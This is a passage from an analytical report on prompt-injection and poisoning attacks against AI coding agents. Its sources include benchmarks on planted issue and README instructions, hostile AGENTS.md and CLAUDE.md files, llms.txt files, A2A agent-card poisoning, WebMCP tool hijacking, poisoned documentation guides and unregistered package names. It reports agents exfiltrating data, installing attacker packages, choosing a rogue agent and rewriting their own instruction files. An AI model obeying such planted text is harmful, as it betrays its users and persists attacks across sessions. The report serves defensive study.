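They started from six issues in two real projects, SymPy and requests, and produced 696 variants by combining four kinds of attack with six ways of delivering the text, such as the issue itself, a comment, an attached PDF or a linked website. They ran every variant on six combinations of agent and model, which makes 4,176 runs. The attacks succeeded in 66.5% of them:

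| Goal of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Install the attacker's package | 96.6% |
| Weaken the project's instruction files | 84.7% |
| Plant a script that runs again later | 59.8% |
| Overload the computer | 24.9% |

The attack on instruction files matters most here because its effects can outlast a single session. The agent reads the issue once, as an ordinary document. If it copies the issue's instructions into AGENTS.md, they are loaded as project instructions at the start of later sessions, possibly for every member of the team.

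The number of runs makes the results look more precise than they are. Five of the six delivery methods had the same success rate, 72.2%, and changing the language, capitalization or position of the text made no difference. Many of the 696 variants therefore probably repeat the same few tests, and two projects are a small sample.

The choice of model had a large effect. Attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time against GPT-5.3 Codex and 41.1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The benchmark's breakdown also lists 41.1% for Claude Code as a whole, although Claude Code also ran GPT-5.4. Since each combination of agent and model ran all the variants, the overall rate implies about 54% for Claude Code across both models.

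Singh and colleagues found that the models, rather than the programs running them, stopped all 1,400 blocked attacks. Yet Codex and Cursor ran the same two models and failed at different rates, 79.2% and 66.5%. The program evidently affects how a model behaves even when the program itself blocks no attacks.

### Where an instruction file ends and a document begins

A README introduces a project to people and often includes the commands for installing it. Agents usually do not load it at the start but open it when a task calls for it, so it enters the context window the same way as an ordinary document. But a person who asks an agent to install the project wants the agent to follow the README's instructions.

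In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how far agents follow instructions in README files. They collected 500 READMEs from GitHub, 100 for each of five programming languages, and added an instruction to send out a private file to the setup or requirements section. They used Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. For each experiment, they drew 200 of the files at random, repeated this three times and averaged the results. They counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached an outside server.

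The success rate reached 85%. Plain commands worked better than polite suggestions, which the agent tended to treat as optional. Most requests to email the file failed, while most requests to copy it to another computer worked. The model seems to have learned to be careful with email but not with other ways of sending a file.

Kao and colleagues also report that attacks worked slightly better from a linked page than from the README itself. Their breakdown by type of attack has only seven trials behind each figure, so the rise from 86% to 100% for uploading a file means seven successes instead of six.

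Fifteen people from a European university then reviewed three of the altered READMEs each, and none identified the planted instruction. The researchers had asked them to improve the clarity of the text and had not mentioned security. The test reasonably approximates casual reading, but it does not measure what a security review would catch. With fifteen people, the result rules out only detection rates above about 18%, at 95% confidence.

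Newer models do better, but their resistance depends heavily on what the user asked for. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) planted attacks in other project files and varied the request. The table gives the attack success rates for its standard wording of each request:

| Request (poisoned file) | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the environment (configuration file) | 31.0% | 25.0% | 17.1% | 5.6% |
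| Run the tests (test file) | 51.3% | 45.0% | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| Fix a bug (test file) | 5.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |

With GPT-5.4 in Codex, a poisoned test file succeeded ten times as often when the user asked the agent to run the tests as when the user asked it to fix a bug. This may be because the agent treats a file's contents as having some of the user's authority when the user asks it to run that file. It may also be because an agent fixing a bug has less reason to run the planted command, but the table doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

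A README's authority therefore comes from the user's request and lasts only for that task. A request to install a project covers the commands needed to install it, but not sending a private file to a stranger. An instruction file has the same kind of permission in every session, without a new request. That permission should still have limits, and a file of project conventions should not change the agent's settings for the whole computer, as the one in Downloads did.

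Claude Code can also turn ordinary documentation into instructions. If a CLAUDE.md contains `@README`, Claude Code loads the whole README as instructions. If `@README` is inside backticks in the file, Claude Code treats it as plain text and doesn't load the README. Claude Code asks for approval before it imports a file from outside the working folder, but this check doesn't cover the project's own README, which is inside that folder. Anyone who edits an imported README is therefore also editing the agent's instructions, perhaps without knowing it.

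Real attacks of this kind appear to be rare so far. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched two million READMEs on GitHub and found hidden text in 5.1% of them. In 1,864 repositories, a model flagged passages that could steer an agent, whether or not they were meant to. Of the 47 real attacks found across GitHub, only four were in READMEs. However, the search covered hidden text, whereas the planted commands in Kao and colleagues' READMEs were visible.

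### Consent to a whole folder

When a user first starts Claude Code in a folder, it displays the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" If the user says yes, it saves the answer for that folder. The security firm Adversa AI reported to Anthropic that a malicious project could then start an attacker's program on the user's computer without another prompt, by supplying an MCP server and settings that approve it. Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic considers accepting the dialog to be consent to the project's full configuration.

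There is a good argument for asking developers only once whether they trust a whole folder. Developers open projects to build and run them, and a malicious author can put harmful code in the build script without using an AGENTS.md. Asking separately about every file would also teach people to click through the dialogs. A single question at least matches the decision developers face, which is whether to trust the folder's authors.

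Adversa AI accepts the boundary Anthropic has set but objects that users can't tell what they are agreeing to. Before version 2.1, the dialog warned that the project could start programs and offered to open the folder without them. The version Adversa AI tested in 2026 did neither. All four agents it compared preselected "yes", and only Gemini CLI listed the servers about to start. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, this protection in Gemini CLI is off by default. Anthropic's current documentation describes a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, though some sessions skip it.

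After that one click, a project's settings can run an attacker's code without the attacker having to persuade a model. Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that sells monitoring and security software, tested a project whose settings made Claude Code look for the standard program `git` inside the project folder first. A program planted there under that name ran before the user had typed anything. Attackers already use project configuration in this way. Google Cloud describes a folder, posing as a coding challenge, with a settings file that downloads and runs an attacker's code when somebody opens the folder in an editor. Google's analysts linked the file to a group they track.

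In automated runs, nobody is there to answer the dialog. Adversa AI found that Claude Code then skips it and starts the project's servers, even for changes proposed by strangers. If folder trust is enabled, Gemini CLI stops with an error unless the operator has bypassed the check.

### Trusting the Downloads folder

The argument for consent depends on the user being able to judge who wrote the files in a folder. She can't do this for Downloads, which can collect files from any website she visits. She can truthfully answer that the folder is hers without vouching for anything in it. If Forever Security is right about browsers, a web page can even add a file without her taking part.

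A hostile AGENTS.md in Downloads may take effect even if she never agrees to trust that folder. KIberblick points out that Claude Code also loads AGENTS.md from the folders above the current one. If she unpacks a colleague's project into a subfolder of Downloads, starts Claude Code there and agrees to trust the project, the hostile file takes effect as long as the project has no CLAUDE.md. The path that Claude Code displays gives her a chance to notice, but she was asked only about trusting her colleague's project.

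Anthropic already treats the user's home folder as too broad to trust permanently. Acceptance there lasts for a single session, and the dialog reappears at the next start. The same rule would suit Downloads. It would let the user reconsider, though a dialog that lists no files would still not show her that a new one had appeared.

After the agent read the instruction file, the attacks still depended on later steps that a vendor can restrict. Codex could refuse to let a sandboxed session start an unsandboxed one, and agents could require a person's approval for any change to their own settings. In the Claude Code test, the approval step and the model's refusals stopped about half of the attempts. Forever Security concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents are built to follow instruction files, but that reasoning holds only for reading the file.

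### Files that change after the user has agreed

Claude Code remembers that a user trusts a folder, but the files in it can change afterward. In NVIDIA's experiment, the hostile AGENTS.md did not exist when the task began. In *IssueTrojanBench*, the agent itself altered the instruction files. A colleague's routine update can also replace them. The user's earlier approval covers these changes only if the user meant to trust everyone who could ever write to the folder.

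For a shared project, that may be close to what she meant. Her colleagues can already change the code she runs every day, the team can review edits to AGENTS.md like any other edit, and the version history shows who made them. The assumption fails when the text comes from outside the team, such as from a dependency, a website or a stranger who posts an issue. The file that NVIDIA's library wrote was also not tracked in the version history.

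A change to the main CLAUDE.md can take effect in a session that is already running, because Claude Code rereads the file from disk after summarising a long conversation.

The client could compare instruction files with the versions it last loaded and show the user what changed, as pinning does for MCP tools. To ask less often, it could skip changes the team has reviewed and ask only about untracked files and the agent's own edits. This rule would have flagged the NVIDIA file before it took effect, but it would have flagged the file in Downloads only if the client also treated a new file as a change.

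### Is it any worse than a compromised dependency?

OpenAI responded to NVIDIA differently than Anthropic did to Adversa AI. NVIDIA reported its attack on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", since a malicious library can already run code.

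OpenAI is largely right about NVIDIA's example. The library is part of the finished program, so its author could have put the five-minute delay in the library and left AGENTS.md alone. Using AGENTS.md does extend the attack's reach, because Codex wrote the delay into the developer's own code, where it would remain after the team had removed the library. The delay also left an environment with no internet access, in a pull request that appeared to come from a trusted process. A reviewer can still catch it by reading the changed lines, which OpenAI had asked NVIDIA about.

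The answer does not apply to the Downloads folder, because it assumes the attacker can already run code, and a text file in Downloads does not give them that ability. As Forever Security points out, operating systems no longer run a program from the internet until the user approves it, while an AGENTS.md file passes as a harmless document. In the Codex test, the file's text led to running code because the agent acted on it. A stranger who posts a malicious issue also starts with only text.

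How much an attacker gains by changing an instruction file after the user has trusted the folder depends on the access the attacker already has. An attacker who controls a dependency that runs with the user's full permissions could do most of the damage without an agent. If the dependency is confined to a sandbox, the attacker gains something if the agent that reads the file can act outside that sandbox. An attacker who can only submit text gains the most.

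## Discovery files on websites and in agent directories

Agents load instruction files from the user's own computer, but they fetch a discovery file from its owner's website, so anyone who can register a domain name can publish one. Besides llms.txt files and agent cards, websites can use WebMCP, which lets a page offer tools to an agent in the visitor's browser. Coding agents also fetch programming guides from shared collections that strangers can add to.

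### The llms.txt format

Howard (2024), in */llms.txt*, proposed that websites publish a short guide for language models alongside the pages they make for people. Ordinary web pages mix their information with menus, advertisements and scripts, which are hard to strip out cleanly, and most sites are too big for a context window. The guide is written in Markdown, a plain-text format for headings and links. The payment company that the online shop uses might publish this one:

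```
# Example Payments

> Card payments and refunds for online shops.

All amounts are in cents.

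## Guides

- [Refunds](/docs/refunds.md): how to return all or part of a payment
- [Test cards](/docs/test-cards.md): card numbers for trying out a checkout

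## Optional

- [Changelog](/docs/changelog.md): what changed in each release
```

An llms.txt file is only required to have a title, on its first line. A summary, some free text and sections of links can follow, and each link can have a note describing it. A model that is short of context space can skip the section headed "Optional". Some sites also publish llms-full.txt, a longer version that usually contains the text of the pages themselves.

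The llms.txt format is a convention, not a ratified standard, according to specification.website's */llms.txt*. Its second version, from August 2026, lets a site link to the file so that agents don't have to guess its address. The name resembles robots.txt, which site owners use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, but llms.txt doesn't set access rules.

### Do agents read these files?

Most llms.txt files seem to go unread. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) summarises studies by Ahrefs and Semrush, which both sell search marketing tools. Ahrefs covered 137,210 domains and found that 28% published the file, but 97% of those files had received no requests. Semrush monitored one site's logs for two months and saw no visits from the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity. An earlier version of specification.website's */llms.txt*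 noted that no major model developer had committed to using the format.

Howard (2024), in *The /llms.txt file, v2*, revised in August 2026, points out that coding agents now routinely fetch a library's documentation so they can call the library correctly, which was largely a prediction when he wrote the first version. This shows that agents read documentation, but not that they read llms.txt. Some sites do direct agents to llms.txt, as the MCP standard does in a line at the top of its tools page.

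Both sides could be right, because Semrush looked for crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, while Howard is describing agents that work for one user. Ahrefs' average also covers every kind of site, and an agent has little reason to visit most of them. The remaining 3% is still about 1,150 files that somebody requested. If those are mostly on documentation sites, a programmer's agent could come across llms.txt often even though most of these files are never opened. An attacker also needs only a way to bring the right agent to the page, even if the page gets little traffic.

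### What 584,107 llms.txt files contain

Common Crawl, which publishes a free archive of the web, studied what the files contain. It requested llms.txt from a random sample of sites it had recently fetched successfully, and llms-full.txt from a smaller sample. It also included sites where earlier crawls had found either file. Of 6,563,125 attempts, 69.8% found no such file. In another 19.6%, the server reported success, but more than half of those returned something else, such as an ordinary web page or the site's robots.txt. After discarding 14,191 empty files, Common Crawl had 584,107 left to analyse.

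About 11.7% of the addresses tried for llms.txt returned a text file. Other estimates of the share of sites with an llms.txt file range from under 0.005% to 28% (Ahrefs), because each study sampled different sites.

Templates produced 68.27% of the files, according to Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt*. Common Crawl identified templated files by the signature that some programs leave, or by removing everything specific to a site and checking whether the rest matched other files. Search marketing plugins wrote 21.6% of the files, and website builders, almost always Wix, wrote 41.4%. The report's summary is less exact and attributes two thirds to "a plugin".

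| Producer | Files | Share with a title and summary | Median number of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wix (website builder) | 241,448 | 94.5% | 3 |
| Not identified | 197,612 | 63.5% | 11 |
| All in One SEO (plugin) | 73,136 | 0% | 138 |
| Yoast (plugin) | 40,509 | 82.3% | 21 |
| GoDaddy (domains for sale) | 14,711 | 100% | 0 |
| Rank Math (plugin) | 12,360 | 0.2% | 85 |

About half of all files (49.90%) have the full layout of title, summary and sections of links. Fewer serve the format's purpose, which is to give a model a short, annotated list of links. Only 32.9% explain any of their links, and 22.6% have no links at all. A correct layout also doesn't show that a file is useful or true. GoDaddy's files all have the required title and a summary, but each one advertises an unused domain name.

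Across the whole collection, 44.4% of files give the address of a working MCP server, and nearly all of those files come from Wix. An agent that can connect to servers on its own can follow such an address and load tool descriptions from a server its user never installed.

To find instructions aimed at the reading model, Common Crawl searched for typical phrases and graded the matches:

- 3,793 files contained mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages.
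- 102 were promotional, for example asking the model always to recommend the owner's product.
- 10 matched the patterns of a classic prompt injection, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.

Common Crawl's researchers then read all ten in the last group. Six were false alarms, including an engineer's articles on how language models work. The four real ones were a bug hunter's labelled trap, a request that the model become a catgirl, a joke about poisoning crawler logs, and a supposed training policy with instructions for the model to bark like a dog and fetch another file. Common Crawl concludes that technically minded people put them there to make a point.

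Openly worded attacks were very rare in llms.txt files in July 2026, appearing in four of 584,107 files, or about one in 146,000. The study can't show that attacks as a whole were rare because, as with tool descriptions, a search for fixed phrases misses other kinds of attack, such as a file that names a package nobody has registered. A hostile site could also have sent Common Crawl's crawler a harmless file. The study covers a single crawl, so it doesn't show a trend, and nobody ran an agent on the files. The 102 promotional files may matter more to users than the four injections, because their owners benefit if an agent presents an advertisement as its own recommendation.

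Common Crawl also found false statements that were probably innocent. In 32 llms.txt files, the site owners said they did not allow its crawler. Common Crawl could check robots.txt for 31 of those sites, and none blocked the crawler, though some closed off a few pages. An agent that trusted llms.txt would have been wrong about the policy of all 31 sites.

### How agents choose other agents

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent hand a task to another. Google released it in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations now support it, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). An agent uses MCP to call a tool and A2A to delegate work to another agent, whose model, tools and plans it can't see. The delegating agent can judge the other only by its card, a file at a fixed address on the provider's website that lists the agent's name, description, skills, address for sending tasks and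 login method.

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, describe how a task is handed over:

1. The user gives her agent a task, along with the addresses of some providers. These can come from a directory or from the agent's settings.
2. Her agent fetches each provider's card.
3. It puts the text of the cards in its context window, and the model chooses a provider.
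4. It sends the task to that provider and passes the result back to the user.

The model is comparing advertisements the providers wrote about themselves. Ghumare observes that the examples listed under a card's skills are "closer to product copy than to documentation", because they influence which agent gets the work.

*Agent In the Middle*, from the security services company LevelBlue, demonstrates how a dishonest provider can exploit this. The company's tester set up four dummy agents. Three were for repeating text, reporting the weather and converting currencies. The fourth was a rogue agent whose card described it as good at everything and contained an instruction to pick it for every task. When the tester asked what one pound was worth in dollars, the model's displayed reasoning identified the currency converter as the most relevant choice, but the model then chose the rogue agent for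 its supposed versatility and priority.

In a real system, the winning agent would receive any private data sent with the task and could return a false answer, such as a slightly wrong exchange rate. The demonstration covers one question put to one unnamed model, so it gives no success rate. The card also combined a boast with an order, so the result doesn't show whether the boast alone would have been enough.

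The benchmark *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can spot a forged card. An agent sees one genuine card and ten altered versions, and the attack succeeds unless the agent accepts only the genuine one. Li, Chu and colleagues ran this and five other kinds of attack on the A2A project's own demonstration systems for travel, healthcare and finance, and several of the six attacks worked every time. An agent that picked one card at random would choose a forgery ten times in eleven, so a high failure rate on the forged-card test would show that the agent can't recognise the genuine card, but wouldn't show that the forgeries are persuasive.

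An attacker can also profit without winning the task. In a simulation for Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), a user asked her agent to book a hotel. The agent had already stored a hotel-booking service's card, and the card's description included an instruction to send the booking details to another address. The model sent the guest's name, travel dates and payment card details to the attacker, then delegated the booking as usual. As in tool shadowing, the attacker used a tool that belonged to someone else, in this case the user's own agent. Keysight sells a product for testing networks against this attack and does not report how often the attack works.

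### Agent cards found on the open web

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for agent cards on 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid ones, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Lane (2026) found while building a public directory that most published agent cards are not actually A2A, so a count of valid cards leaves out other attempts to publish one. A search of public websites also misses cards in private directories, which the A2A Project suggests for companies and marketplaces.

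Two people read all 310 cards and judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card's text was closer to pushy advertising than to theft. It promoted an agent called Einstein and said, among other marketing claims, that Einstein should be the top recommendation for anyone seeking crypto agents. The reviewers judged only the cards' text, and nobody tested what Einstein did with the work it received.

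The study also tested whether a separate language model, with no tools of its own, could screen cards before an agent reads them. On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that people had marked as suspicious or malicious and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 45.7% of the harmless cards, which would make it nearly useless as an automatic filter. When the researchers planted attacks in real cards, the best model caught 97.0% of them and wrongly flagged one of the 60 unaltered cards (1.7%). Results on a third set, which a model had written from scratch, ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% depending on the screening model.

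A2A lets providers sign their cards, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that the claims in a signed card can still be false. Reading the card more carefully doesn't solve this either, because a card can leave out some of the agent's abilities. Li and colleagues include an attack of this kind, in which the card itself is modest and harmless.

### Web pages that offer tools

WebMCP applies the idea behind MCP to web pages. Code in a page registers tools that the visitor's agent can call instead of working out which buttons to click. A shop could offer one tool that searches its products and another that pays for the basket. WebMCP is still a draft that Chrome offers in a public trial, and Search Engine Journal's *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents* notes that most websites have not yet exposed any tools.

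The agent can act as the user wherever she is logged in, which makes hostile text more dangerous. Chrome (2026) warns agent developers that such text can arrive through tool definitions or tool output. Depending on the route, the attacker may be the site's owner, someone whose code runs on the page, or another visitor.

**The site's owner** can put commands in the tool descriptions, as with any MCP server, but may be able to get a user's personal data without them. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a set of slides from Microsoft, gives the example of a tool for finding dresses. The tool needs a size and a price, but a site could add parameters for age, location and pregnancy, and an agent that knows these things about its user might fill them in.

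Web pages often load scripts from advertisers and other companies. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if an attacker controls one of those scripts and uses it to register tools. Their agents did four tasks: saving an article, emailing a sales report, paying for a basket of goods and updating a driver. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker.

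| What the script did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Task still completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed a real tool's name before the site did | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Replaced a real tool during the visit | 100% | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Added a tool described as a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Did the same in a description of 1,203 words | 35% | 0% | 72% | 85% |

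In the first two attacks, the script didn't have to persuade the model, because the model called a tool with the right name and couldn't identify who provided it. Those attacks usually broke the task, so a user might notice the problem. Attacks that added steps succeeded less often, but most tasks still finished normally.

Lee and colleagues also tried marking the malicious tool as read-only, a label that Chrome recommends for tools that change nothing. With the label alone, the attack succeeded in 87% of tests on average in one scenario, where the tool was named as an audit logger, but in only 6% across all four tasks with other tool names. The label's effect on the model's choice therefore depends on the rest of the setup. A false label might also let a malicious tool avoid a request for confirmation, because Chrome advises agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless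 its description or label clearly states otherwise.

These tests used a substitute for Chrome's own version of WebMCP, so the rates may differ in a real browser. The attacker's script can do a lot of harm without an agent, since it already runs on the page. The attacker gains most from an agent when the agent has information that the page doesn't, such as details from the user's other tabs.

Two simple rules reduced the success rate of every attack in the table to 0%. One rule tied each tool name to the source that first registered it, and the other limited the data that tools from outside sources could receive. The agents still called the malicious tools in most attempts, but no data leaked.

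**Other visitors** can attack an agent through a site even if its owner is honest and its code isn't malicious. Suppose a shopper asks her agent to compare two kettles. The agent calls the shop's tool for reading reviews, and one reviewer has written an instruction for AI agents. The instruction enters the agent's context window as output from the shop's own tool, whose description is accurate.

A shop knows that strangers wrote its reviews, but an agent reading them may not. Chrome (2026) therefore advises websites to label any tool that returns such text with `untrustedContentHint`. The label doesn't block anything by itself, so the agent's developer has to tell the model what it means. The developer can also put markers around the text, or encode it so that an attacker can't fake the end marker. Encoding makes the text about a third longer. Chrome regards these measures as ways to lower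 the risk and adds fixed limits, such as restricting the sites an agent may contact during a task and asking the user to confirm important actions.

Search Engine Journal also suggests labelling a review tool as read-only, since reading a review doesn't make a purchase. The label is accurate, but an agent that asks for confirmation only before making changes will read a hostile review without asking. The agent has to ask before it acts on what it has read.

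### Poisoned guides in a shared collection

Context Hub is a free collection of programming guides for coding agents, introduced by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Anyone can propose a guide, and once the maintainers accept it, agents can fetch it through an MCP server. By March 2026 the collection held more than 1,000 documents.

LAP Blog's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* reports an experiment by Mickey Shmueli, who develops LAP, a competing product. LAP builds its documentation from official specifications and accepts no public contributions, so the result favours its design. Shmueli discloses this and publishes the records of each run.

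Between 20 and 23 March 2026, Shmueli wrote two poisoned guides, one for linking bank accounts with Plaid and one for taking payments with Stripe. Each guide included a nonexistent package in its installation commands and sample code. Each also contained an instruction for the agent to add a rule to the project's CLAUDE.md requiring the package. Shmueli served the guides from a local copy of Context Hub and uploaded nothing to the real collection.

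Claude Code then set up a small project from each guide. Shmueli used three Claude models at four levels of reasoning effort and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 240 runs. A script checked the files for the package's name.

| Model | Guide | Added the fake package | Changed CLAUDE.md | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Plaid | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Haiku | Stripe | 40 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
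| Sonnet | Plaid | 21 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Sonnet | Stripe | 14 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Opus | Plaid | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Opus | Stripe | 0 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

Overall, the agent added the fake package in 115 runs (48%) and warned the user in 77 (32%). In some Sonnet runs, the model described the package as suspicious but added it anyway. Such a warning helps only if somebody reads it before installing the project's packages.

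Opus never added the package to the code, which at 95% confidence rules out a rate above about 4%. But in 15 runs with the Stripe guide, it wrote the package into CLAUDE.md, where later sessions would load it as one of the project's rules. With the Plaid guide, Opus gave warnings more often as reasoning effort increased, from five of ten runs at the lowest level to all ten at the highest. Haiku gave no warnings at any level.

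A real attacker would register the package's name first, so that its code could run with the developer's permissions during installation.

Shmueli measured these rates only with a system prompt that told the agent always to consult Context Hub and to follow the setup steps in the documentation. People do give agents such instructions, but an agent that found the same guide through a web search might be less likely to trust it.

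The experiment also skipped review by Context Hub's maintainers, who could have rejected the guides. Shmueli argues that this review was weak, because the maintainers accepted new documentation within hours but left three proposed security fixes unreviewed. Speed alone doesn't prove that they would have missed a made-up package, but testing that would have meant submitting a poisoned guide to a collection that real programmers were using.

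## False and outdated statements about a project

Shmueli's poisoned guides combined an order to the agent with a false claim about which package to install. An attacker can use the false claim without the order. An honest company can publish a similar false claim by accident, for instance by renaming a package and forgetting to update its installation guide. Either way, the agent tries to do what the user asked but has false information about the project.

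### Calling a trusted tool obsolete

Guo and colleagues tested an attack that falsely calls a tool deprecated, meaning that its makers advise against using it and may remove it. The attacker offers a substitute for a tool the user already has and makes this claim about the original in the substitute's description. In one example, an email tool with "v2" in its name comes with the claim that the older version is unavailable. If the agent believes this, it uses the attacker's tool instead.

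They tested the lie ten times against each of four harmless tools. For comparison, they tested descriptions that praised the attacker's tool as the best option.

| Tool to be replaced | Attack worked when the description called the original deprecated | Attack worked when the description praised the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Fetch | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Search servers | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
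| Use tool | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The deprecation claim worked in 35 of 40 runs and the praise in 29, a gap that chance could explain. With only ten runs per tool, a result of eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

The paper doesn't report how often the agent chose the attacker's tool when that tool's description made no special claim, which would sometimes happen with two tools for the same job. In a separate test of tools with confusingly similar descriptions, the attack worked in half of the runs, the rate expected if the agent chose at random. The praise may therefore have had no effect for the last tool in the table. The description in the deprecation attack combined a false statement with a direction to use the attacker's tool.

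Deprecation notices are often true, and agents need to act on them. Clerk, which provides login services for websites, announces in *Migrate away from Middleware-based auth checks* that `createRouteMatcher()` still works but will be removed in the next major version. Developers use this function to choose which pages require a login. An agent writing new code for a Clerk customer should follow the notice. It can also find support for the notice outside the guide, because the function logs a warning when it runs. Guo and colleagues' false notice has no such support, but an agent would have to check to find that out.

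### Why a command filter misses a false statement

Rashidi's filter looked for a commanding phrase together with a sensitive term. The sentence "The old search tool is deprecated" contains neither. A developer could add "deprecated" to the list of suspicious words, but the filter would then flag every legitimate deprecation notice. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner similarly flagged legitimate descriptions that mentioned another tool.

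A more sophisticated filter has the same limit if it reads only the description. Suppose two companies use servers with identical descriptions that call the old search tool deprecated. This is true at the first company, but an attacker made it up at the second. Because the descriptions are identical, the filter will treat them the same way, so it either blocks the true notice or allows the false one. To tell them apart, it needs information from another source, such as the old tool's maker.

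Training a model to treat third-party text as information and not as orders doesn't solve this either, because a liar wants exactly that treatment.

A tool's description can also be false about the tool itself. Guo and colleagues describe a tool that claims to supply live share prices but has no database behind it, so the agent passes invented prices on to the user. They report that this kind of attack worked in seven of ten runs. In another demonstration, the code of a share-price tool returned $100 for every company. The model normally receives a tool's description and answer but not its code, so a plausible answer does not reveal that the description is false, whether the mismatch is deliberate or a programmer's mistake.

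### Official guides to packages that nobody owned

In August 2026, Alon Hertz and colleagues at Pandex, an Israeli startup, published a study of false statements in llms.txt and llms-full.txt files on the websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports that they scanned 6,214 live domains and found 8,265 files. One file on each of 120 sites, about 1.9% of the domains, pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain name.

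TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* gives possible reasons: a company may have renamed or abandoned a package, somebody may have copied a name wrongly, or a language model may have written the documentation and invented the name. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* also lists packages that the company has moved elsewhere or not yet released. The packages belonged to six public collections, including npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. The unclaimed web addresses included expired domains and abandoned subdomains at hosting companies.

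Such a mistake becomes dangerous in stages:

1. A company publishes an installation command with a package name that nobody has registered. The command produces an error, which is annoying but harmless.
2. A stranger registers the name and uploads a package. This doesn't require access to the company's website.
3. An agent reads the guide and runs the command. It now works, and the stranger's code runs with whatever permissions the agent has.

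The company's text stays the same throughout. By registering the name, the stranger removes the error that would have revealed the mistake.

The researchers registered a handful of the unclaimed names to test whether agents would install packages with those names. They uploaded harmless packages that contacted the researchers' server when run. The first contacts came from what the researchers identified as Fortune 500 companies, and a few dozen more followed from large companies and startups. Each package also recorded the chain of programs that had started the installation. These records led back to coding agents, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. None of the three agents' developers had responded to requests for comment when the findings came out.

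Published accounts disagree on some of the figures. Two more accounts are *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) and *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026), the latter from a Japanese security site.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 15,000 | Companies at the start of the search | 三村 |
| 8,265 | Files found | Schneier, Heaton, TechRadar |
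| 8,565 | Files found | 三村, Tom's Hardware |
| 120 | Files with at least one unclaimed package or domain | Schneier, Heaton, TechRadar |
| 227 | Installation commands in those 120 files | Heaton |
| 237 | References to missing or outdated packages | Tom's Hardware |
| More than 237 | Package names, domains and subdomains that a stranger could claim | 三村 |
| 4 minutes | Time until the first installation | 三村, Tom's Hardware |
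| Under an hour | Time until a Fortune 500 company responded | Schneier, Heaton, TechRadar |

The times are compatible, since four minutes is under an hour. 三村 also reports that a second Fortune 500 company responded within the hour. The two file totals can't both be right, and they differ by only one digit, so one is probably a typing error. The figures of 227 and 237 also differ by one digit, but they may count different things, because one command can contain several names and a file can mention a web address outside a command. None of these differences affects the main finding.

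A few dozen installations don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the same files and installed nothing. The record of programs shows that an agent ran the installation, but not whether it got the name from llms.txt, another page with the same mistake, or the model's training. The researchers have withheld the companies' names while the companies fix the problem, so outsiders can't confirm who was affected.

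Hertz's team also ran controlled tests, using five configurations of leading models and two command-line agents. 三村 reports that in some cases the team gave the agent only a company's name and a task, and the agent found the official documentation on its own and installed an unregistered package from it. Unlike Shmueli's experiment, this shows that an agent can make the mistake without being told to consult a particular source, though 三村 does not say how often this happened.

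### The package in Clerk's documentation

The researchers found that someone else had already claimed one of the names. Clerk's package `@clerk/eslint-plugin` checks whether a website's private pages require a login. It includes a command, `clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`, that adds missing login checks. Clerk's documentation advised readers to run this command with `npx`, a program that comes with npm.

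When someone enters a command, `npx` first looks for it among the packages installed in the project. If it isn't there, `npx` downloads and runs the npm package with the same name as the command. Clerk had no package with the same name as its command, so the instruction was correct only for a developer who had already installed Clerk's plugin. If an agent skipped the installation step or ran the command in a different project, `npx` would download and run a package from whichever stranger owned the name on npm.

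Clerk's guides put the installation first. But an agent may read only part of a page or find the command in a search result, and nothing in the command showed that it depended on an earlier step.

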